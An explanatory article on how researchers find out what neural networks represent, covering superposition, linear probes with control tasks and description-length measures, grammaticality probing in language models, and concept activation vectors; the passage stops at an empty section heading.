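# How to find out what a neural network has learned: probes, concept vectors, example search, input synthesis and similarity measures

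## What is a learned representation, and what would count as knowing something?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Anyone with access to the finished network can print out every weight and every intermediate number, but none is labelled as standing for, say, fur or a plural noun.

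Interpretability researchers try to supply the names. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys over 300 works, focusing on "inner" methods, which study a network's internal parts. Five families of inner methods use the lists of numbers that layers produce. Researchers train a small classifier on the lists, find a direction that stands for a concept, search for the inputs that most strongly activate one part of the network, construct such inputs from scratch, or compare the lists from two networks. People often describe the results by saying that a network "has learned" or "knows" something, which can mean several things.

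### Activations, units and directions

Each element of a layer is a unit, often called a neuron. The number that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations for every input, and this list is the layer's representation of the input. We can picture the list as a point in a space with 500 dimensions, one for each unit. Different photographs correspond to different points, and training influences where those points are.

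Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers call any intermediate activation a representation, while philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that stand for something and help to explain behaviour. In the machine-learning sense, a layer has a representation of a photograph even if no one ever finds a meaning in it.

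Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a network that sorts animals to illustrate a common account of what the layers of an image classifier contain. In this account, the first layers detect colours and textures, the middle ones eyes, ears and fur, and the last ones whole animals. The training labels don't mention fur, so if the network has a fur detector, it emerged because fur helps to tell the animals apart.

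Some units fit this description well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly excited one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

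A meaningful quantity can also be spread across many units. A direction is a weighted combination of units. If the activations are *h*₁, *h*₂, … and the weights of the direction are *w*₁, *w*₂, …, an input's score along the direction is *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … . A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The best-known directions come from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

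In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a property of the input a feature, and they call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. When two features are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the layer's activations are *x*₁**W**₁ + *x*₂**W**₂, where **W**₁ and **W**₂ are the two directions. They expect networks to favour this arrangement because every layer begins by taking weighted sums. A unit in the next layer can therefore pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to recover.

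Whether single units deserve special attention depends on the layer. They don't in a word embedding, because one could rotate the whole space, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that come next, and get a network that behaves identically even though every individual number has changed. This doesn't work in a layer that applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, so features there are somewhat more likely to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues stress that this alignment is not guaranteed.

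### Why one unit often responds to unrelated things

InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share some subtle visual property and concluded that they do not. The unit reacts to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and separately to shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Language models also have polysemantic units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Geva and colleagues, who identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

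The leading explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more features to store than units to store them in. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to hold them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

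Arranging five features in a pentagon makes them interfere with one another. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are equally spaced, and only one feature is present, at strength 1. Reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along the two neighbouring directions gives about 0.31, and along the two far ones about −0.81, although those four features are absent. The network then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the −0.81s but leaves the 0.31s as interference. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the reading for the absent feature is 0.62, which is a serious error. Packing features this tightly therefore helps only if they seldom occur together, which is why the network did it when they were rare.

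Real layers have far more than two dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that when many directions are packed into a space, their squared overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so doubling a layer's width halves the interference.

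How much of this happens in large trained networks is less settled. The same 2025 paper analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with its toy model. That is good evidence that such models hold more features than dimensions, the condition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as *m* ≫ *d*, but it does not explain why any particular unit is polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a unit can respond to several things without superposition. For example, if two features lie at right angles in a two-unit layer and both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each unit then reacts to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions. Polysemantic units also occur in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained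 model.

Whatever the cause, a name given to a single unit may describe only part of what the unit responds to, and a combination of units may represent a concept more cleanly than any one of them. Researchers try to find those combinations automatically with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a representation as a few active elements from a large dictionary.

### Four senses of "the network knows"

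When a language model processes the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", saying that it knows the subject is plural could mean that this information is present somewhere in its activations, or that a simple decoder, such as a small classifier, can extract it. A stricter meaning is that the model uses the information, for instance to choose "are" over "is". It could also just mean that the model outputs the correct answer when asked whether the subject is plural.

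In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation, and found much the same divisions between presence, decodability and use. They decline to rank these senses because each serves a different kind of research. Confusion starts when researchers report evidence for one sense as evidence for another.

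Presence has an exact definition. Let *H*(*Z*) be the entropy of a property *Z*, which measures how uncertain one is about it beforehand, and let *H*(*Z* | *R*) be the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation *R*. The information that *R* carries about *Z* is the difference:

*I*(*R*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*)

If half of all sentences have plural subjects, the initial uncertainty about whether a sentence's subject is plural is one bit. A representation that fully determines the answer carries one bit of information about it, and an unrelated representation carries none.

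For language models this is a very weak test. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the standard kind of language model two different texts practically never produce the same final representation. The proof covers models that start from random weights and learn by the usual step-by-step adjustment. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two texts with the same representation. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the activations at one layer. It works through the text position by position, trying candidate words or word fragments until one reproduces the observed numbers. The activations therefore still contain whatever a grammarian could work out from the sentence.

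A network's layers cannot add information about its input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about Google's language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT's representation is a fixed function of the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about a property than the sentence itself. If different sentences also get different representations, BERT's representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

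Decodability is about how easily information can be extracted. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system rearrange the same information until a weighted sum is enough. Most researchers use a linear classifier as their simple reader because the next layer of a network can also compute a weighted sum. This choice is a convention, and Baker and colleagues argue that a linear reader may be too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It may be too weak because single neurons in a brain can do more than take weighted sums, and too strong because it has access to everything, while neurons have connections to only some of their neighbours. Whether something counts as decodable therefore always depends on the kind of reader used.

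Whether a system uses information is a causal question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller steering by the map uses only the information about the streets, so in Yetman's account the map represents the streets but not the ink. The corresponding test for a network is to alter its activations and see whether its behaviour changes as we would expect from their supposed content. For example, if we change the activations thought to encode a plural subject so that they encode a singular one, the model should write "is" instead of "are".

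Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. In one example, a model rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state marks the word as a verb and the rest of the network uses that state accordingly.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) observes that a model can use a property only if some extractor, however complicated, could in principle recover it from the representation, but that recovering the property does not establish that the model uses it. A linear classifier's failure to recover a property does not rule out use either, because the network could rely on information in a format that the classifier misses.

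What a network says is the easiest sense of knowing to observe, and it too differs from the others. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what three open language models, each with seven to nine billion weights, expressed and what could be read from their activations. The questions asked for facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse. For each of about 1,700 questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and marked them right or wrong. They scored knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. With one right answer and four wrong ones, a ranking that puts the right answer above three of the four scores 0.75.

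They computed this score in two ways. The "external" score used only the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, including the probability of answering "True" when asked to check an answer. The "internal" score came from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions. The internal score was higher in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

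Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. In the terms above, it is information that a simple reader can decode but the model does not output. The experiment does not show whether the model uses this information.

None of the four senses amounts to knowledge as philosophers usually understand it, which also depends on how the knower came by a belief and whether it is justified. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) instead proposes using tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, to credit a network with knowledge that it does not hold as explicit rules. The proposal ties knowledge to structures inside the model that explain its behaviour, so of the four senses it is closest to use.

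### The five families of methods

The table lists what each family needs and what it produces. The only new term is "gradient", which is a list of rates. Each rate tells how much a number, such as a unit's activation, would change in response to a tiny change in one part of the input or one activation in an earlier layer.

| Family | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Examples with labels for the property of interest | A small classifier, and its score on new examples |
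| Concept vectors | Examples that show the concept and examples that do not; gradients as well, to test the concept's effect on an output | A direction that stands for the concept |
| Example search | A large collection of inputs; labels as well, if a program is to name the pattern | The inputs that excite a unit or direction most, or the label that fits its activations best |
| Feature synthesis | Gradients of a unit's activation with respect to the input; no dataset | A constructed input that strongly excites the unit |
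| Representation comparison | A second network, and the same inputs for both; usually no labels | A score for how alike the two representations are |

The grouping follows Räuker and colleagues, who sort methods by the part of the network that they explain. Their survey lists example search and feature synthesis under methods for individual neurons, and concept vectors, probing and representation comparison under methods for whole internal representations. The boundaries are loose, since example search works on a direction as well as on a unit, and probing and concept vectors both fit a classifier to a layer's activations. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) distinguishes concept vectors from probes by their output. A concept vector comes from one yes-or-no linear classifier per concept, whereas a probe typically chooses among several labels, such as parts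 of speech.

Räuker and colleagues write in their survey that example search and related methods, which they call dataset-based, are limited by the diversity of the examples and the quality of the labels. For example, nobody can discover that a unit responds to snow by testing it only on summer photographs. Probes and concept vectors have the same limits, because they also learn a concept from examples that somebody chose and labelled. Feature synthesis does not depend on a dataset, which Räuker and colleagues consider its advantage, but a person still has to look at the constructed image and decide what it shows.

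Räz traces the difficulty to an old philosophical problem, which is that a set of examples never fixes a single meaning because the same examples fit several concepts. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every aeroplane in the collection is a shiny tube, those pictures can't show which of the two the network is responding to.

The families also differ in which sense of knowing they can test. A probe directly measures decodability. Representation comparison measures whether two networks hold similar information in a similar format, which also concerns what could be decoded. Feature synthesis shows how the input causes a unit to activate, since every detail of the constructed image is there because it raised the unit's activation. Finding out whether the rest of the network uses that activation takes a separate experiment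 that intervenes on the activation itself.

### An invented example

The following numbers come from no real network. Imagine a layer with just two units. The first responds to horses and the second to grass, so both are much tidier than the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1. Six images give these activations:

| Image | What it shows | Horse unit | Grass unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Horse on grass | 2 | 2 |
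| B | Horse in tall grass | 2 | 3 |
| C | Street | 0 | 0 |
| D | Street with a grass verge | 0 | 1 |
| E | Horse on sand | 2 | 0 |
| F | Empty meadow | 0 | 3 |

Images A to D form the *small set*. All six together, A to F, form the *full set*.

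## What does a successful probe show?

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied probes, the small classifiers trained on a network's activations, to image networks. In one experiment they attached a probe to each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and trained every probe to predict the category. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between.

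As in the visual system, the later layers add no information but make the existing information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as rows of code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

### How researchers fit a probe

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* to test whether six open language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They began with labelled inputs, taking 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books as grammatical examples and inserting, deleting or shuffling words to make ungrammatical partners. Such labels are easy to produce but imperfect. A language model that checked a sample judged about 94% of the altered sentences to be ungrammatical.

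They then ran every sentence through the network and recorded its activations. The network was frozen, meaning its weights stayed fixed, because further training would change what they wanted to measure. A language model produces a representation at every layer for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), so they had to choose a layer and a token. Wang and colleagues used the last token, usually a full stop, because these models process text from left to right and only the last representation can reflect the whole sentence. They trained a separate probe for each layer and kept the one that did best on the fifth of the data they had set aside for such choices. Probes on the middle layers generally did best.

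The probe itself was a logistic classifier. It multiplies the activations **h** by weights **w**, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise a loss. If *y* is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, the loss over *N* sentences is

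−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + α‖**w**‖²

A sentence adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α. This kind of loss has no local minimum worse than the best solution, so an unlucky starting point cannot explain a poor score.

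Finally, the researcher scores the probe on examples not used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Another common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. New examples are necessary because a probe with enough weights can fit even random labels. Some early layers of image networks have several million activations, so Alain and Bengio recommend giving the probe only a random subset or averaging over regions of the image.

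### A perfect score from the wrong unit

The invented example shows that a probe can score well without detecting the intended concept. Suppose we want to detect horses but give the probe only the second unit, which responds to grass. In the small set, this unit's activation is 2 and 3 for the images with horses and 0 and 1 for the images without, so a threshold of 1.5 classifies all 4 images correctly. In the full set, the horse on sand is below the threshold and the empty meadow is above it, so the score drops to 4 out of 6. Testing on new images would not have exposed the problem if they had shown the same kinds of scenes as A to D.

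Giving the probe both units helps only partly. With a very weak penalty on large weights, a logistic probe fitted to the small set classifies an image as a horse if 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 3.5. The horse on sand scores 4 and the meadow scores 3, so the probe gets both right, though narrowly. With a very strong penalty, the two weights become equal and the rule becomes *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 2.5, which gets both images wrong. Both rules classify the small set perfectly, so accuracy on that set can't show which rule is better.

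### What a score has to beat

A probing score of 87.8 can't be judged high or low without a comparison, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. The simplest baseline is to guess the most common label every time. A more demanding one is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, because a probe can decode a property even from a network that has learned nothing. In Alain and Bengio's experiments, the layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

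*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the people's emotions. The paper similarly reports that a simple probe on the activations of a version of BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. This is possible because random layers preserve information about the words in a review, and words such as "awful" predict the verdict well. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and testing whether the trained network does significantly better. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

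Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It trained a logistic classifier on each prompt's word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones. It also tried pairs of words, short runs of letters, and prompt length alone. If such a classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network computes anything beyond the wording.

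Probes often outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a question calls for and tested them on 220 questions with deliberately misleading wording. The probes scored 79% on the misleading aspect, against about 62% for each of three text-only classifiers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the steps that models take when they reason in writing, and its probes also did better overall. The one exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, where the text-only classifier did slightly better because models mark that step with stock phrases.

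### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can also do well by memorising. Suppose a probe has to label each word with its part of speech. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word from its representation can learn a list of words and their usual tags. It would score well even if the network did not represent nouns as a group.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memorising can take a probe. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, out of the same 45 tags that the real task uses, and gave a word its random tag wherever it appeared. Then they trained the same kind of probe on these tags. The network cannot have learned tags that the researchers made up afterwards, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call this a control task, and define the selectivity of a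 probe as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table gives their results in per cent. A hidden layer is an extra layer inside the probe that lets it compute more than a weighted sum.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
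| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones, so memorising could easily explain its small advantage. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

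Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their tags. They also probed an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings. Accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6. Someone comparing only the accuracies might have concluded that the second layer had learned hardly anything about parts of speech.

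Control tasks of this kind work for properties of words because words recur, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. The idea still applies if one can identify a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning, once transplanted, would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by working out each state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

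Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracted parts of speech by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective method in the study. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes random tags easier to learn.

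### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to provide him with one.

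In the "online" version, Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without any probe, which costs log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on these examples, and Alice uses it to send the next batch more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last of *S* batches. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of batch *i* + 1 | their representations), summed over *i* = 1, …, *S* − 1

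where *p*ᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first *i* batches. If a simple pattern connects the representations to the labels, the probe finds it early and the later batches cost little. If the probe has to memorise every word separately, the message stays long. In another version, which Voita and Titov call variational, Alice sends the probe's weights too, and the fitting removes units that are not worth their cost.

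Description length can reveal differences that accuracy misses or understates. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its accuracy was a poor measure of what the layer had learned about grammar. The online message was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They also compared a trained ELMo with one whose layers above the word embeddings were random. When the task was to name types of phrases, accuracy was 86% for the trained model and 78% for the other, while the message was 570 kilobits long for the trained model and 1,081 for the other.

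### Should a probe be simple or powerful?

These remedies treat a powerful probe as a danger. Pimentel and colleagues think that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can. If *T* is the property and *R* the representation, the average loss of any probe *q*, in bits, gives a lower limit on the information in the representation:

*I*(*R*; *T*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*_q(*T* | *R*) is the loss on the whole population of examples, which researchers estimate from a test set. A better probe has a lower loss, so its limit is closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe "learning the task" and a representation containing the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising probes for memorising, since memorising words is part of learning a language. Random tags are also an odd comparison, because "love" can be a noun or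 a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's score needs a baseline, and propose stripping the context from each representation so that only the word remains. The gain is how much more information the full representation carries than the word alone. Using powerful probes, they compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word embeddings, and found a positive gain for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12%. They conclude that parts of speech are a poor test of what BERT adds, because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech.

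A perfect probe would measure a fact about the language. Since BERT's representations contain the same information as the text, the gain would show how much context matters for a word's part of speech, whichever network one probed. Supporters of simple probes instead want to know how a particular network arranges the information, and whether its next layer could easily use it. Hewitt and Liang also found that powerful probes often wrongly tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because they combined signs of "plural" and "name" that the network keeps separate. Pimentel and colleagues instead see these errors as a reason to look for an even better probe.

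However, simplicity cannot be the only goal. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with a code that has a 1 in the position for the current word and 0 everywhere else. A simple enough probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from this code than from BERT, even though the code only identifies the word. The paper recommends training probes of many sizes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and comparing the resulting curves. It also recommends harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, where probes did far better with BERT and similar models than with word embeddings.

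The camps differ less in practice than they do in argument. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz, who found that control tasks and Pimentel's word-only baseline are almost equivalent in theory and in experiments. Powerful probes estimate whether information is present, while simple ones estimate how easily it can be decoded. A language model's representations practically always determine the text, so they contain any information the text does, and it is more informative to measure how easily that information can be decoded. A simple probe measures this only if the same probe does worse on word identities and on the representations of an untrained network.

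### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A low probe score does not show that the network fails to represent a property, although early probing papers often took it to mean this. In the invented example, suppose we want to know whether an image contains a horse or grass but not both. This is true of D, E and F and false of A, B and C, and the values of the two units determine the answer for all six images. Yet no linear probe can classify all six correctly. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between A and C, so a linear probe that scores both below its threshold must also score this point below it. But (1, 1) also lies inside the triangle formed by D, E and F, so a linear probe that scores those three above the threshold must score it above. A probe with a small hidden layer can classify all six images correctly.

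Powerful probes can also miss information that a representation contains, particularly when training data is limited. In Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while their best probe on fastText left 0.23. BERT's representation of a word in context determines which word it is, and the word determines its fastText embedding. BERT therefore contained everything the fastText probe used, but training on about 38,000 words was not enough for the BERT probe to find it.

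### Grammaticality in 25 language models

Linguists distinguish ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, but people often make this mistake. Critics of language models argue that a system trained to predict likely text cannot make this distinction. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for the distinction in the final layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights.

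Their main test material, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of English sentence pairs, each built around one construction. A typical pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The probe was about as simple as a probe can be. Li and Kim averaged the representations of the grammatical sentences (**μ**₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (**μ**₀), and took the difference:

**θ** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀

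They first centred the representations by subtracting each token's average, so that the token's identity could not affect the result. A sentence **x** counts as grammatical if **θ** · **x** is greater than zero. A probe built from two averages has little capacity to memorise, so this design largely avoids the problem that control tasks were invented to detect.

For each test, Li and Kim fitted the probe 100 times on different samples, usually of 1,600 sentences, and compared it with probes fitted on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly better than the shuffled version and at least five percentage points more accurate. They chose the five-point threshold after another control, in which they fitted probes on the word just before the error, such as "dogs" in the example, when neither sentence contains an error yet. The accuracy of those probes was within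 about three points of the shuffled ones.

In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted the probe on example sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. It succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest Qwen model. They then took the 40 sets that mark where the error occurs, fitted a probe on each, and tested each probe on all 40, for a total of 1,600 combinations per model. At the end of the sentence, the probes succeeded in 94% of the combinations for Llama 3.1 8B and 8% for the smallest model. Leaving out the combinations within the same grammatical phenomenon reduced success by only about 2% on average, whereas it should have fallen sharply if each kind of error had its own direction. Accuracy was still between 2% and 11% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, depending on the model, so the shared direction does not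 capture everything.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were really detecting likely sentences. They fitted new ones on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should ruin any probe that relies on probability. The largest loss of accuracy in any model was 3.2 points. Plausibility and truth were harder to separate from grammar. About 11% of grammar probes also worked on sentences that differed in such properties, compared with 56% that worked on other grammar sets. To remove the overlap, Li and Kim took the direction **φ** for those other properties and subtracted the part of **θ** that points along it:

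**θ**′ = **θ** − (**θ** · **φ** / ‖**φ**‖²) **φ**

The corrected probes did about as well as the originals. When **φ** came from other grammar probes instead, the corrected probes could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which confirms that the subtraction removes what it should.

The direction also carried over to other languages, though better in some models than in others. In the Llama models, probes fitted on English worked nearly as well on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin as probes fitted on those languages, but they were much less successful in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B.

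A probe counts as successful here if it finds a reliable difference, even if it would make a poor grammar checker. The successful English probes in the five strongest models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues reached higher scores with fitted weights and a well-chosen layer. Their probes were trained only on randomly damaged sentences, but they beat the models' own sentence probabilities on tests of real grammatical errors. The probabilities did better on pairs that differed only in plausibility. Two teams found a similar separation with different probes and different kinds of errors, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

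Li and Kim's main experiments do not include an untrained network, so they do not measure how much of the separation comes from training. The smallest model nearly fails even though it has the same general design as the larger ones, which suggests that random mixing of words is not enough to produce the separation.

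## What does a concept vector add, and does it capture the intended concept?

Li and Kim used their grammar probe as a direction, not just a classifier, when they subtracted another direction from it. Any linear probe can be used this way because its weights **w** are perpendicular to the boundary between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects. Moving the activations along **w** therefore raises the probe's score faster than moving them the same distance in any other direction. A concept vector is such a direction that we take to represent a concept people can name, such as "striped". We can use it to sort new images by how striped they are, or to test whether a step towards "striped" would raise the network's score for "zebra".

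### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test of this kind, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects examples of a concept and a set of random images. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels, and 30 pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough. The user then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector **v**.

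The rest of the network turns the layer's activations **h** into a score *g*(**h**) for a class such as "zebra". The sensitivity of this score to the concept, for an image *x*, is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim [*g*(**h** + ε**v**) − *g*(**h**)] / ε = ∇*g*(**h**) · **v**, as ε goes to 0

The formula adds up the rates in the gradient ∇*g*(**h**), using the concept vector as weights. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a tiny step along **v** raises the class score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

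TCAV score = (images of the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all images of the class)

A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture. A score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison between the concept's scores and those of random vectors.

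Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the image. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, while for cucumbers the image mattered more when the captions were less reliable. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

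### A high score for a concept that does not matter

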